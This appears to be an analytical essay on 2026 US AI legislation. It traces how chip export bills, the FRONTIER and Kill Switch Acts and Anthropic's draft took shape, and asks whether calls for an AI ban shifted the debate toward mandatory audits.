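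Two days later Sen. Tim Scott agreed to include three chip bills in the final defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Scott was the last committee chairman whose consent the measures needed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of the machines that make them. Equipment makers won a concession that would let them keep servicing some machines in China with permission. In early December both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it.

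In 2024, the defence act left out the CREATE AI Act, which had sponsors from both parties and placed no requirements on companies. The 2026 package, by contrast, may include binding limits that would cause several companies to lose a large market. Committee consent and the support of party leaders evidently matter more than mildness in getting a measure attached. The chip bills had finished texts, targeted a rival country and benefited from a timely scandal, and these advantages mattered more than Nvidia's opposition.

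These limits would put no safety duty on American developers, who might find chips easier to buy. They could slow Chinese developers, but critics argue that shutting Nvidia out of China would give the Chinese company Huawei a protected market where it could improve its own chips. Tracking chips is more directly linked to safety law, because CAIP's model law and proposals for an international ban both depend on knowing who holds large amounts of computing power. Nvidia's industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but days before the deal, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

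### Whose drafts shaped the new bills

The FRONTIER Act is based mainly on its sponsors' own June draft, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) confirms. Outside groups then helped change the draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, credited the bill's narrower limit on state law to "substantial engagement and feedback". The November floor went further in the direction that ARI, Bullock and the state legislators had urged. Because they were responding to a written draft, they could object to particular clauses.

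Anthropic's draft closely resembles the July bill. Both would have outside evaluators warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. Both would also limit state law in the same three areas and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. Anthropic published the framework behind its draft in June, and the July bill appeared before the draft itself became known. Either could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on the same discussions with experts.

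CAIP's argument for having a bill ready before a crisis therefore looks sound, even though nobody has traced a clause to CAIP's own bill. The drafts used in 2026 belonged to members of Congress and to a developer that could keep revising its proposals. CAIP had closed a year earlier, so it could not keep revising its bill.

### Wording and staff from earlier laws

State transparency laws supplied much of the wording. Baker Botts says Anthropic's draft uses language from California's laws, and its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The $100 million figure matches SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the $500 million figure matches SB 53, which he signed, so the Act seems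 to draw on both.

The stepwise strategy's claim about staff has weaker support. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the June draft would have written CAISI into law. The July bill instead gave the central role to a new under secretary of commerce, and the Kill Switch Act gave it to Homeland Security. CAISI's testers could move to a new office within Commerce, but CAISI's existence did not lead either bill's sponsors to put it in charge. NIST, its parent agency, appears mainly in milder proposals, such as Sen. Mark Warner's plan for testing models, which is also called the SAFE AI Act but is separate from the House outline.

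A modest step did help to train legislators. In the previous Congress, Obernolte chaired and Lieu co-chaired a 24-member House task force on AI, which studied the subject but had no power over developers. Obernolte went on to write the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, and Lieu wrote the Kill Switch Act with Rep. Nathaniel Moran. Two state legislators, Wiener and Rutinel, have now won seats in Congress as well. Both built their reputations on ambitious bills, one vetoed and the other replaced before it took effect.

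### Did the ban make audits look moderate?

The timing is evidence against the idea that the proposed ban made audits acceptable, since Illinois's legislature and the June House draft both endorsed mandatory audits before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September. Yudkowsky and Soares had called for a ban a year earlier, but no one has shown that their call influenced either text. Bullock found that the change in the debate after the Mythos announcement was most noticeable in Trump administration officials, who had previously dismissed such risks. They are unlikely to have changed their minds because of a demand from the left.

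The ban could have had more influence on proposals about recursive self-improvement. After September, Trahan proposed auditing it, Amodei proposed slowing it, and Rep. Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit it until federal safeguards were in place. Amodei presented his plan as an alternative to a pause, so he may have gained from the comparison. But the idea predates the September bill, since ARI had asked for regular reports on automated AI research earlier in 2026.

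Republican sponsors have given other reasons for their support. Houchin cited the Hugging Face breach. Maloy spoke two months after Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. She said her bill would give companies clear rules, bring in outsiders to check their work and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.
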